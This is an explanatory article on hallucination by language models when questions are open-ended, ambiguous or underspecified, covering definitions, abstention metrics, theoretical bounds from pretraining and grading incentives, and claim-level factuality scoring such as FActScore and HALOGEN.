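# Hallucination in open-ended and ambiguous questions posed to language models

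## What hallucination means when a question has several acceptable answers

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Developers train a model in two stages. During pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. During post-training, developers train the model further on sample answers, then on answers that people have rated against each other, and more recently on problems with checkable solutions. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes this post-training sequence as typical.

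A language model answers a question by computing a probability for every possible next token, picking one, appending it to the text and repeating. The pick usually involves chance, so the same question can produce different answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

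Researchers use "hallucination" to mean a plausible statement by a model that is false or is not supported by a source supplied with the question. The word comes from psychiatry. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports that some authors object to it, arguing that a model is indifferent to truth and does not misperceive anything.

### Conflict with the world and conflict with a source

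The two halves of the definition have different histories. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the original sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any part of a summary that the source document does not support, even if that part is true. As models became more capable, the term also came to mean factual error about the world.

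*Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) uses "faithfulness" for conflicts between a model's output and its source, and "factuality" for conflicts with real-world facts. A model makes a faithfulness error if it is given an article about disappointing earnings and says that the company beat expectations. Saying that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature is a factuality error, because Jon Fosse won it.

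The two tests can give different results for the same reply. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, the user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on general question answering might call it correct. Liu and colleagues want every test to define its "reference world" (the facts that determine what is true), what the model can see of it, and which source takes priority when sources conflict.

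### Open-ended, ambiguous and underspecified questions

An open-ended question has many acceptable answers that differ in content, length or form. For example, no two good biographies of Marie Curie are the same, but any of them would satisfy a request for one.

An ambiguous question has two or more plausible readings that call for different answers. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) use the example "Which type of rock is most common in the Earth's crust?" from AmbigQA, a dataset of search questions with their possible readings. The answer is granite if the asker means the continental crust, and mafic rock, such as basalt, if the asker means the oceanic crust.

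An underspecified question leaves out information needed to determine a single answer. In an example from Kirichenko and colleagues, a dog owner has a prescription for prednisone at 5 mg per kilogram and asks how much to give the dog, but does not mention its weight.

Ambiguity and underspecification overlap, since a question that leaves out a place or date has a separate reading for each place or date it could mean. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, treat ambiguity as one form of underspecification and sort underspecified questions into four types. They found that these questions are common in standard tests and harder for models.

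| Type | Example | What the asker would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Missing component | What is the capital? | The country or region |
| Undetermined reference | When did the Giants last reach the playoffs? | The football team or the baseball team |
| Undetermined perspective | When did the First World War break out? | The political or the military sense of "break out" |
| Undetermined standard | Which were the best smartwatches of 2023? | What counts as best |

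The types differ in how many readings they allow. A model could answer for both Giants teams in two sentences, but it could not cover every standard by which someone might rank watches.

In *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) write F(q) for the set of acceptable answers to a question q, and count any answer outside the set as a hallucination. F(q) has one member, Poland, if q asks for Marie Curie's country of birth, but it can have many if q is open-ended or ambiguous. The definition compares wording, a limitation that Li and colleagues acknowledge, so a correct answer in a form that nobody listed falls outside the set.

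It also groups together cases that should be kept separate. Any good biography of Curie will satisfy the person who asked for one. "Granite" and "mafic rock" both belong to F(q) for the rock question, but only the second is useful to a student of the ocean floor. We can give each reading d its own set, F(d), so that F(q) is the union of these sets, and write d₀ for the reading the asker intends. An answer can then be in F(q) but not in F(d₀).

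### The richest club in the championship

The question in the title of Huang and colleagues' paper comes from Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google search queries. The dataset's reference answer is Manchester City. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered Leicester City, which counted as an error.

Huang and colleagues point out that the question doesn't specify the championship, the measure of wealth or the date. In English football, "the Championship" is the second division, and Manchester City were playing in the division above it when Google released the dataset in 2019, so the reference answer fits only a looser reading of the word. Leicester City did play in the second division in the 2023–24 season, but whether they were its richest club depends on the measure, since ranking clubs by yearly revenue, the players' market value or the owners' fortune could each give a different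 answer. GPT-4o's answer was therefore not necessarily false just because it differed from the reference answer.

Suppose the asker means the second division in a particular season and ranks clubs by revenue. A reply that names a nonexistent club is false on this and every other reading, so it lies outside every F(d). Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT first said that the letters can stand for different things depending on context, but the answer it then offered, "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", was wrong.

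The reply "Manchester City" would fail differently. If the club had the highest revenue in the top division that season, the reply correctly answers a question the asker did not mean, so it is in F(d) for some reading d but not in F(d₀). The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues gives a more everyday example, in which a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model responds about cellphones.

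A fluent answer can also omit the reading of the question it is based on. The truth of "Leicester City is the richest club in the Championship" depends on a season and a measure that the sentence leaves out, although it looks complete. It might be true on the intended reading, but the asker cannot tell. If the reply had included "by revenue, in 2023–24", anyone with a different question in mind could have spotted the mismatch.

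### Which failures are hallucinations

The non-existent club is a hallucination under any of the definitions above. Researchers disagree about whether a true answer to a question the user didn't intend is also a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues exclude it in their 2025 paper because their definition of error depends only on the prompt and the response, not on what the asker meant. Liu and colleagues' definition also excludes it, since each claim in the answer is true of the reference world. But Li and colleagues, like Alansari and Luqman, count some replies as hallucinations only because they depart from the user's instructions, and misreading a question is close to that.

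Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, define a hallucination as an incorrect answer given with no expression of uncertainty, and they judge correctness against a fixed reference answer. By that definition, "Leicester City" is a hallucination. They then ask the question again in different wordings. If any rewording produces the reference answer, they label the error a "semantic illusion", meaning that the model had the knowledge but misapplied it. If none does, and the model never expresses uncertainty, they label it a "confabulation". This procedure is sensible for clear questions, but when a question is ambiguous, a rewording may simply lead the model to the other reading, and the procedure would then classify a misread question as misapplied knowledge.

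People disagree partly because they use the word "hallucination" for different purposes. A true answer to the wrong question can mislead a user as badly as an invented one, but the two errors need different fixes. Correcting a false statement about a club's revenue takes better information, whereas a model that misreads a question needs to ask for clarification or state its assumption. This is a good reason to reserve "hallucination" for statements that are false or unsupported by their source. Under this definition, answering without saying which interpretation was chosen is a failure of disclosure, and it is a hallucination only if the answer is also false.

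Researchers in the field use the term much more loosely. Kim and colleagues audited text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025 and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so.

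### Abstention, coverage and selective risk

Abstention is a reply that doesn't commit to an answer, whether the model says "I don't know", declines or asks for more information. A clarifying question, such as "Which division do you mean?", asks the user for the missing information. A hedge, such as "I think" or "might", marks a statement as uncertain, but the model is still making the statement.

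Studies differ in what they count as an abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues include replies with caveats and some partial answers. Kim and colleagues group "I am not sure but maybe" with "I don't know". The same hedged reply can therefore count as an attempt in one study and an abstention in another, which matters when comparing their error rates. Abstention is also important in arguments about whether hallucination can be avoided. In *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, since a model can abstain when uncertain.

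Abstaining can prevent errors, but it leaves questions unanswered, and two measures together show this tradeoff. Coverage is the share of questions that a model attempts, and selective risk is the share of attempted answers that are wrong. Suppose two models are given the same ten questions. Model A answers all ten and gets six right, so its coverage is 100% and its selective risk is 40%. Model B abstains on four and gets five of the other six right, so its coverage is 60% and its selective risk is about 17%. Model A has the higher plain accuracy, the share of all ten questions answered correctly, by 60% to 50%, although it made four times as many errors.

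Real models show the same pattern. Kalai and colleagues reported in 2026 that on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstained more and made far fewer errors.

Suppose model B's one wrong answer is "Leicester City". If the scorer accepts any answer that is true on some plausible reading of the question, and this one is, B's selective risk falls from 17% to zero. If B had instead asked which division the user meant, its selective risk would also be zero, but its coverage would drop to 50%. A single unclear question can change the scores this much, and real test sets contain many. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites AmbigQA's finding that over half of the questions in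 an open version of Natural Questions are underspecified.

A system can decide when to abstain by scoring its confidence in its best answer and giving that answer only if the score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the scores track correctness, also lowers selective risk. The aim, according to *Uncertainty-aware Language Modeling for Selective Question Answering* (2023), is to answer as many questions as possible while keeping accuracy at a given level. Cole and colleagues measure this as the highest coverage at which at least 80% of attempted answers are right, which means a selective risk of at most 20%.

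### Uncertainty about the answer and uncertainty about the question

Low confidence can have two quite different causes. The model may lack the fact, or the question may leave open which fact the asker wants. Cole and colleagues call the former epistemic uncertainty and the latter denotational uncertainty, the denotation being what the question means. They write the probability that a model gives answer a to question q as a sum over the possible readings d:

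P(a | q) = Σ_d P(a | d) × P(d | q)

P(d | q) is the probability that the question has reading d, and P(a | d) is the probability of the answer given that reading. Two models can each split their answers evenly between Manchester City and Leicester City for different reasons. One gives each division a 50% chance of being the one the asker means, but within each division it puts all its probability on one club as the richest. The other puts all its probability on one division and splits it evenly between the two clubs. The models can't be distinguished by their answer probabilities alone.

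Staliūnaitė and colleagues use the broader statistical term "aleatoric uncertainty" for uncertainty inherent in the input, which they describe as irreducible. When a question is unclear, however, asking the user what they meant can reduce the uncertainty, even though more training can't. One of their example questions is about the name for mixing up the letters of a word, where "anagram" and "dyslexia" are both valid answers. A model that alternates between the two may not lack any knowledge, and a system that treats this variation as a sign of error would flag a good answer.

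Some aleatoric uncertainty also remains after a question is clarified. Staliūnaitė and colleagues also include the question of whether the Middle Ages were the Dark Ages, where the uncertainty comes from conflicting evidence. The collapse of Roman institutions supports a yes, while the intellectual achievements of the Islamic and Carolingian worlds support a no.

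## Theory: why training and scoring reward a guess

In their 2026 *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues give two reasons why models often guess when they lack a fact or cannot tell which fact the user wants, instead of saying so. First, pretraining leaves a model prone to error on facts that follow no pattern, even if everything in its training data is true. Second, the tests that developers use to compare models give more points for guessing than for abstaining.

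### Writing text and judging it

The argument about pretraining starts with the task of deciding whether a text is valid or an error, which looks easier than writing one. Kalai and colleagues call this the "is it valid?" problem. Half of the examples come from the training data, which they assume is free of errors, and the other half are random errors.

A program can learn to spot a misspelling such as "Greatings" because spelling follows regular patterns, but it can't learn to spot a wrong birthday this way because birthdays follow no pattern. In OpenAI's summary of the work, Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to labelling photos of pets. A program can learn to label the photos "cat" or "dog", but no program could learn to label them with each pet's birthday.

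Any language model can do this sorting, because it assigns a probability to every text. We can accept a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above some cutoff, and reject it otherwise. The proof uses a cutoff of 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. A model that matched its training data and rarely wrote errors would tend to put valid texts above the cutoff and errors below it, so it would also sort well. If nothing can sort the texts well, a model that matches its training data must therefore write errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

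err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| err | The probability that the model writes an error |
| err_iiv | The share of "is it valid?" examples that the model sorts wrongly |
| V | The set of plausible texts that are valid, including "I don't know" |
| E | The set of plausible texts that contain at least one falsehood |
| δ | The gap between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the cutoff and the probability of those same texts in the training distribution |

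The bars in |V| and |E| mean "the number of texts in".

The proof covers the two ways of sorting a text wrongly. The model accepts any error above the cutoff, and also writes it with at least the cutoff probability. The model rejects valid texts below the cutoff, and δ limits how much of their probability it can move above the cutoff. The rest of that probability must stay below, where valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E|, so the remainder goes to errors. The factor of 2 appears because valid texts make up only half of the sorting examples.

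A model is calibrated when its probabilities match how often things happen, and a small δ is a weak form of calibration. Kalai and colleagues expect pretraining to make δ small. If δ were large, raising or lowering the probabilities of all texts above the cutoff together would fit the training data better, and training would tend to make that change.

For example, suppose a model must give the birthdays of people it has never read about, and it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each question has 364 errors and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". Every date has a probability of 1/365, just below the cutoff of 1/364, so the model rejects every reply and err_iiv is 1/2. No reply is above the cutoff, so δ is zero. The bound on the error rate is then 1 − 2/364, or about 99.5%, and the actual rate is 364/365, or about 99.7%.

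Now suppose the model always replies "I don't know", although the text it was meant to imitate gives dates. It makes no errors, but δ is 1, so the bound falls below zero and rules nothing out. This is why Kalai and colleagues call hallucination inevitable only for base models, which have been through pretraining but not post-training. They point out that anyone could use a database of answers, a calculator and a default reply of "I don't know" to build a system that never hallucinates.

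### Facts that appear once

The bound doesn't give a value for err_iiv. Kalai and colleagues derive a more specific result for "arbitrary facts", where each question has one correct answer that nobody could work out from the answers to other questions. They call a question a singleton if the training data answers it exactly once, ignoring abstentions. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

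err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question c. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. With a billion training examples and δ at zero, the two correction terms take off about one percentage point, leaving 19%.

The singleton rate is relevant to errors because it estimates how much the model has never seen. The facts that are in the training data need not cause errors themselves. The idea comes from Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 100 sightings and 20 are of species seen only once, the next bird has roughly a 20% chance of being a new species. In the same way, many birthdays that appear only once in the training data suggest that many others are missing from it. Kalai and colleagues also describe a perfectly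 calibrated algorithm with an error rate close to the singleton rate, so no general argument could raise this minimum by much.

The result fits how rarely models get a country's capital wrong, since most capitals appear many times in training data. But models often invent references to books and articles, even though most real publications are mentioned in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be a poor model, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Their 2025 preprint has a clearer example of a poor model. They asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The answer can be worked out from the question, so the error did not come from rare facts. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, spelled out the word and counted correctly.

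### What the bound implies for open-ended questions

Open-ended questions can raise or lower the bound. Suppose a user asks for the birthday of any player in an orchestra, and the players have 100 different birthdays between them. There are then 101 valid replies, counting "I don't know", and 265 errors. If the model knows none of the birthdays and again guesses evenly, the bound drops from 99.5% to about 62%, and the actual error rate from 99.7% to about 73%. A blind guess is more likely to succeed when more answers are acceptable, and the term |V|/|E| accounts for this.

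Longer answers have the opposite effect. If the user asks for one person's birthday and the day of their death, there are 365 × 365 = 133,225 pairs of dates and only one is right. A request for a biography combines the two effects, since it has many acceptable answers but far more unacceptable ones.

The theorem is also weak for a mixture of questions. In the version with prompts, the bound subtracts a ratio, which is the largest number of valid replies to any question divided by the smallest number of errors for any question. If a set of birthday questions includes one request for a biography with more than 364 acceptable versions, this ratio exceeds 1. The remaining terms, 2 · err_iiv − δ, never total more than 1, so the bound is negative and therefore useless for the whole set.

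The theorem alone therefore does not predict that models hallucinate more on open-ended questions. It doesn't predict that they hallucinate less, either, because an error rate can be far above its minimum. The singleton result doesn't show which is true, because it assumes one correct answer per question. A model writing a biography, by contrast, can choose which facts to include, and could in principle keep to facts it has seen many times.

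Kalai and colleagues discuss the subject only briefly in the preprint. They write that "hallucinations often arise for open-ended prompts" and give a biography as the example, but they don't compare such prompts with short questions or cite any measurements. To fit biographies into the theory, they would count a response as an error if it contains any falsehood, but they add that it would be natural to consider degrees of hallucination.

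This choice has a large effect on the numbers. Suppose each claim a model makes has an independent 2% chance of being false. A one-claim answer is wrong 2% of the time, but a biography with 30 claims has about a 45% chance of containing at least one falsehood, even though the model is equally reliable per claim.

The preprint also cites theoretical work that bears more directly on open-ended writing. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025) studied the conflict between avoiding invalid text and producing a wide variety of valid text. As Kalai and colleagues summarise the results, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text. But a user who wants one biography of Marie Curie doesn't need the full range, so a model could satisfy that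 user with a narrow selection of well-known facts.

### Context that the model cannot see

Ambiguous questions fit the pretraining theorem less well than open-ended ones. Kalai and colleagues write of their landline example that "such ambiguities do not fit our error definition". They suggest extending the theory to include "hidden context", which the model never receives but a judge could use to decide whether the response is an error.

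Without that extension, an answer that is true on any plausible reading would presumably count as valid, so an ambiguous question would have slightly more valid replies than a clear one. If two people share a name and have different birthdays, the ratio |V|/|E| rises from 2/364 to 3/363, which barely changes the bound. The theory also doesn't penalize answering about the wrong person, so it can't explain why a model would misread a question, and it gives no reason to expect more false statements when a question is ambiguous.

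### Why tests reward a guess

Post-training can remove many of the errors that pretraining leaves behind, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other reply, including "I don't know" and a clarifying question, so any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer.

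This proof covers ambiguous questions. It represents the test-taker's uncertainty as uncertainty about which answers the grader will accept. A model might be unsure because it doesn't know the fact, or because it doesn't know which reading of the question the grader has in mind. In both cases, guessing has the higher expected score.

In their opening example, Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek in November 2025 what PGGB stands for, without mentioning a field. GPT-5 answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which doesn't match the letters. All three were wrong. The researchers remark that a reliable human assistant would have admitted not knowing or asked for more context. On most tests, either reply would have scored zero, the same as the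 invented names.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, in which language models grade replies to real user chats on a scale of 1 to 10. Even its grading instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user, but a 5 or 6 for a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations.

A small change in scoring can reverse a ranking. If SimpleQA deducted a tenth of a point for each wrong answer, GPT-5-mini (16.0% right, 20.8% wrong) would overtake o4-mini (20.6% right, 76.8% wrong).

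This arithmetic explains why models have an incentive to guess, but not how strongly they respond to it. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use test scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms, and so end up selecting models that guess. But developers have other aims too. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of the SimpleQA questions, even though abstaining earns no credit under the usual scoring. Kalai and colleagues also note that OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's description of how its models should behave, states that asking for clarification is better than giving confident information that may be wrong.

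### Guessing, asking and the size of the penalty

Suppose that, for the earlier question about the most common rock in the Earth's crust, a model assigns a 60% probability to the asker meaning the continental crust and 40% to the oceanic crust. It has a 90% chance of answering correctly for either one. Its best guess is to answer for the continental crust, which gives it a 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% chance of matching the answer the asker wants. Asking which crust they mean would score zero, because the test ends after one reply.

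Now let a wrong answer cost L points. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L. Guessing beats asking when this is above zero. Rearranging p − (1 − p)L > 0 gives p(1 + L) > L, so the model should guess only if p is above the threshold

t = L/(1 + L)

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score for guessing | Score for asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
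| 0 | 0% | +0.54 | 0 | Guess |
| 1 | 50% | +0.08 | 0 | Guess |
| 3 | 75% | −0.84 | 0 | Ask |

The choice changes at a penalty of about 1.17. A test designer can also start from a threshold and work out the penalty, which is L = t/(1 − t). (The 2025 preprint gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

The 46% chance of losing points combines two failures. If a wrong answer for one crust is never the right answer for the other, the model has a 36% chance of giving a true answer about the crust the asker didn't mean, and a 10% chance of saying something false about the crust it chose. Most of the penalty in this example therefore comes from misreading the question, not from hallucination.

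The result also depends on which answers the grader accepts. If it accepts a correct answer for either crust, the guess has a 90% chance of being right and an expected score of +0.6, even with a penalty of 3. Asking is better only if the penalty is above 9. Error penalties therefore encourage clarifying questions only if the grader accepts a single reading and the model accounts for the chance that it has chosen the wrong one.

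Scoring a clarifying question at zero also undervalues it. In a real conversation the user can reply "the oceanic crust", and the model then has a 90% chance of answering correctly. With an error penalty of 3, the expected score is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points, minus something for the user's extra time. The penalty makes asking score better than a risky guess, but asking still scores no higher than "I don't know". A model could also answer for both crusts in one reply, which would give it the same 90% chance of including the answer the user wants, if the grader allows it.

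Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question. Testing four models, they found that a technique for reducing hallucinations lowered accuracy when the penalty was not stated but raised scores when it was. They acknowledge that real users rarely say how confident they want a model to be.

### An argument that hallucination control is impossible

Kalai and colleagues allow for a model that abstains whenever it is unsure. Karpowicz (2025) argues in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* that hallucination control has a limit that more data and better training can't remove. The main theorem in the revised paper applies only when a model's internal parts compete over the same fact.

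Karpowicz treats the writing of a reply as an auction. The bidders are components of the model, such as attention heads, which pick out relevant earlier parts of the text. Each component has some knowledge and bids to influence the reply. The argument uses mechanism design, the part of economics that studies how to set rules for people who hold private information. An ideal system would have four properties:

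- **Truthfulness:** each component does best by reporting its knowledge accurately, whatever the others do.
- **Conservation:** the charges and credits given to the components add up to zero. Karpowicz interprets this as a rule against creating information from nothing.
- **Participation:** no component with relevant knowledge loses by taking part.
- **Optimality:** the reply is the best one that the available knowledge supports.

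According to the theorem, no system can have all four properties when its components contest a fact. Roughly, components contest a fact when they all hold it, so each one's decision to reveal it changes the value of the others' reports.

A simplified case shows why. Two components know the same fact, and the reply is worth 1 if at least one reveals it and 0 otherwise. Truthfulness and optimality determine each component's charge except for an adjustment, which can depend only on what the other component reports. For the accounts to balance, the two adjustments must add up to 0 if neither component reveals the fact and to 1 if either or both do. But if the total is 0 when neither reveals it and 1 when either does so alone, each component's report adds 1. The total must then be 2 when both reveal it, so the accounts can't balance.

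The theorem is about this imbalance, which Karpowicz interprets as confidence that the components' knowledge doesn't justify. Karpowicz states that it does not prove that any reply is false. The paper also applies a related form of accounting to a tiny language model continuing the words "The quick brown". The model correctly predicts "fox", but the accounting still shows an imbalance. Dividing the model into components differently changes the size of the imbalance, even though the model's output stays the same.

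The theorem also depends on requiring honesty to be the best policy in every case. Karpowicz notes that the accounts can balance if honesty only has to be the best policy on average. The paper's title therefore overstates the theorem, at least if a hallucination has to be false or unsupported.

### Whether the argument applies to a model that can ask

Karpowicz gives the example of a user who asks about the outcome of diplomatic talks when the model has information that the talks took place but not about how they ended. Karpowicz considers four replies: abstaining, inventing an outcome, giving the available information while acknowledging that the outcome is unknown, and expressing uncertainty about everything. The paper does not include a clarifying question among them, and its definitions exclude one because they treat every response as an assertion.

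The definitions also give each query a fixed set of true and relevant facts, but an ambiguous question has no single set until someone chooses a reading. A user who answers a clarifying question effectively replaces the original query with a new one that has its own set.

We could extend the theory by treating a clarifying question as a response that asserts nothing. It would then do badly on Karpowicz's measure of hallucination cost, which adds up what a reply invents and what it leaves out, so lower scores are better. Suppose a complete answer contains three equally important facts. A reply with two of them and one invented claim scores 2, one for the omission and one for the invention. A clarifying question scores 3 because it leaves out all three facts. The partly invented reply scores better because the measure covers only one reply and not the rest of the conversation, which is much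 the same reason that guessing beats asking on an ordinary test.

The theorem could still apply after the user has clarified the question, since the model's components might conflict over the new answer too. But Karpowicz notes that the obstacle disappears if a single reply can express the whole relevant truth. That is plausible for "Which type of rock is most common in the oceanic crust?", which has a short, complete answer, but much less so for a biography of Marie Curie, because no reply of ordinary length could contain everything true and relevant about her life. The argument is therefore more relevant to open-ended questions than to ambiguous ones that the user has clarified. Under the theorem, a model can still avoid false statements in a biography by writing a shorter, suboptimal account that contains only facts it has learned.

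## Measurements of open-ended answers: counting false claims in long text

A biography may contain dozens of statements, most of them true and a few false. Marking the whole text right or wrong doesn't show how many there are of each. Researchers therefore usually measure hallucination in long answers by splitting them into single factual claims and checking each one, a method called claim-level scoring.

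### How claim-level scoring works

Min and colleagues introduced a widely used version, FActScore, in 2023. As Lage and Ostermann describe it in *OpenFActScore* (2025), the automated procedure has three steps:

1. A language model splits each sentence into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information.
2. A search program finds the five Wikipedia passages most relevant to each atomic fact, and another language model reads them and labels the fact true or false.
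3. A program divides the number of facts labelled true by the total number of facts.

Suppose a model writes: "Marie Curie, a native of Warsaw, moved to Paris in 1891. Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics and won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering radon." We can score this by hand.

| Claim | Supported? |
|---|---|
| Curie was a native of Warsaw | Yes |
| Curie moved to Paris in 1891 | Yes |
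| Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics | Yes |
| Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry | Yes |
| The chemistry prize was for discovering radon | No (it was for radium and polonium) |

The score is 4/5, or 80%. If the splitting model had kept the last two claims together, the score would have been 3/4, or 75%. FActScore does not penalize omissions, so a model can raise its score by writing less. This biography would have scored 100% if it had stopped after "Chemistry".

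FActScore assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues tested it on biographies because these come close to meeting the conditions, whereas an essay on the causes of the First World War would not.

A true claim can also fail the check. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, give the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that correctly names the director of *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore rejected the claim because Flaherty's Wikipedia page does not support it. Zhao and colleagues had three people with full internet access check 786 claims, and compared the majority verdicts with those of three automatic scorers. FActScore agreed with the majority on 70% of the claims. SAFE, which runs several Google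 searches per claim, agreed on 84%. BAFE, the researchers' own scorer, which tries Wikipedia and then Google, agreed on 89%.

Even BAFE misjudged about one claim in nine, which is a lot when the model being tested gets only a few percent of its claims wrong. Such scores are better for comparing models than for stating how often any one of them is wrong. When Lage and Ostermann replaced the OpenAI models inside FActScore with freely downloadable ones and rescored the same biographies by ten models, GPT-4's score fell from 73% to 50%, but the ten models stayed in the same order.

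Claim-level scoring can also count true claims as false when the model misreads the question. Suppose a user asks for a biography of someone who shares a name with another person, and the model accurately describes the other person. If the scorer checks the claims against the intended person's page, it will mark nearly all of them false. Zhao and colleagues mention D-FActScore, a variant that other researchers designed for ambiguous names.

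### Error rates on nine tasks

*HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) extended claim-level scoring from biographies to nine tasks, with 10,923 prompts and about 150,000 responses from 14 models. Six of the tasks call for an answer. In the other three, the model should decline, for example when a prompt asks about a famous meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, whose lives did not overlap. Most tasks have their own unit to check and their own checker. For code, a program looks up each imported package in the Python package index. For scientific references, a program looks up each title in the Semantic Scholar database.

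The "hallucination score" is the share of unsupported units in a response, averaged over the prompts that the model answered. It is a claim-level relative of selective risk, so it needs reading alongside coverage. These are the results for GPT-4, one of the two strongest models in the comparison:

| Task | Hallucination score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising a news article | 3% | 100% |
| Importing packages in code | 4% | 100% |
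| Simplifying a text | 5% | 100% |
| Writing a biography | 13% | 95% |
| Counting and listing items that meet a condition | 63% | 100% |
| Answering yes or no and justifying the answer | 86% | 100% |

GPT-4 did worst on the yes-or-no questions, which allow the least freedom. These included whether a number is prime and whether a series of flights connects two cities, so many of the errors probably came from poor reasoning. The tasks differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of openness, but the results show that freer answers don't always contain more errors.

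Coverage matters most for the biographies. Llama-2 70B had a lower hallucination score than the smaller Llama-2 13B (34% against 51%), but it wrote only 65% of the biographies, while the smaller model wrote all of them. When Ravichander and colleagues graded each biography by the share of it that was supported and counted each refusal as zero, the smaller model scored higher.

They also searched large collections of web text for the source of some errors. When Llama models named the wrong university for a US senator, the right one was commonly in the web text. Of 29 packages that Llama-3 70B invented, 21 appeared there, and some of the invented packages they examined were names of files in somebody's project. The web text is only a stand-in for the models' undisclosed training data. Still, the finding suggests a model can hallucinate about facts it has probably seen, as well as about facts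 missing from its training data, as in Kalai and colleagues' theory.

### More answers with an error, or more errors per claim

As the earlier example of a 30-claim biography showed, a long answer is more likely to contain a falsehood even if the model is equally reliable on every claim. In general, if each of n claims has an independent probability e of being false, the chance of at least one falsehood is

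1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

With e at 2%, as in that example, the results are:

| Claims in the answer | Chance of at least one falsehood | Expected share of claims that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 10% | 2% |
| 20 | 33% | 2% |
| 50 | 64% | 2% |

The chance of a falsehood rises with length, but the share of false claims does not.

The middle column changes if errors cluster. If 100 answers contain 20 claims each and 40 of the 2,000 claims are false, the claim-level error rate is 2% however the errors are distributed. But the number of answers with at least one false claim varies. It is about 33 if errors are independent, 10 if each affected answer contains four false claims, 2 if every claim in those answers is false, and 40 if no answer contains more than one.

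Zhao and colleagues tested whether false claims cluster in biographies written by GPT-4o. A false claim made the next claim slightly more likely to be false (a correlation of about 0.1), but had no detectable effect on claims after that. This suggests the independence formula is a fair approximation within one biography. However, their method compares each claim with the average for its own biography, so it cannot detect whether errors are concentrated in biographies of obscure people.

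The unit of counting can reverse a ranking. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports how often five models invented software packages when writing code. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package, since 5.0% of the packages it named did not exist, but the lowest rate per response, since only 2.2% of its responses contained an invented package. The rate per response was low mainly because the model refused 32% of the requests, and a refusal contains no packages. For all five models, the rate per response (2.2% to 3.4%) was below the rate per package (3.6% to 5.0%). The formula gives the reverse when every response names at least one package. The results probably differ because many responses named no packages and the invented names clustered in responses that named many.

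### What happens as an answer gets longer

Each claim can also become less reliable as a model writes more. *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) asked models for lists of 25 items when far fewer existed, such as 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have only five. Pythia-12B almost always gave the correct answers it could, then false ones, and then repeated itself. The other models followed the same order. The models still went on to give false answers even without the number 25 in the prompt.

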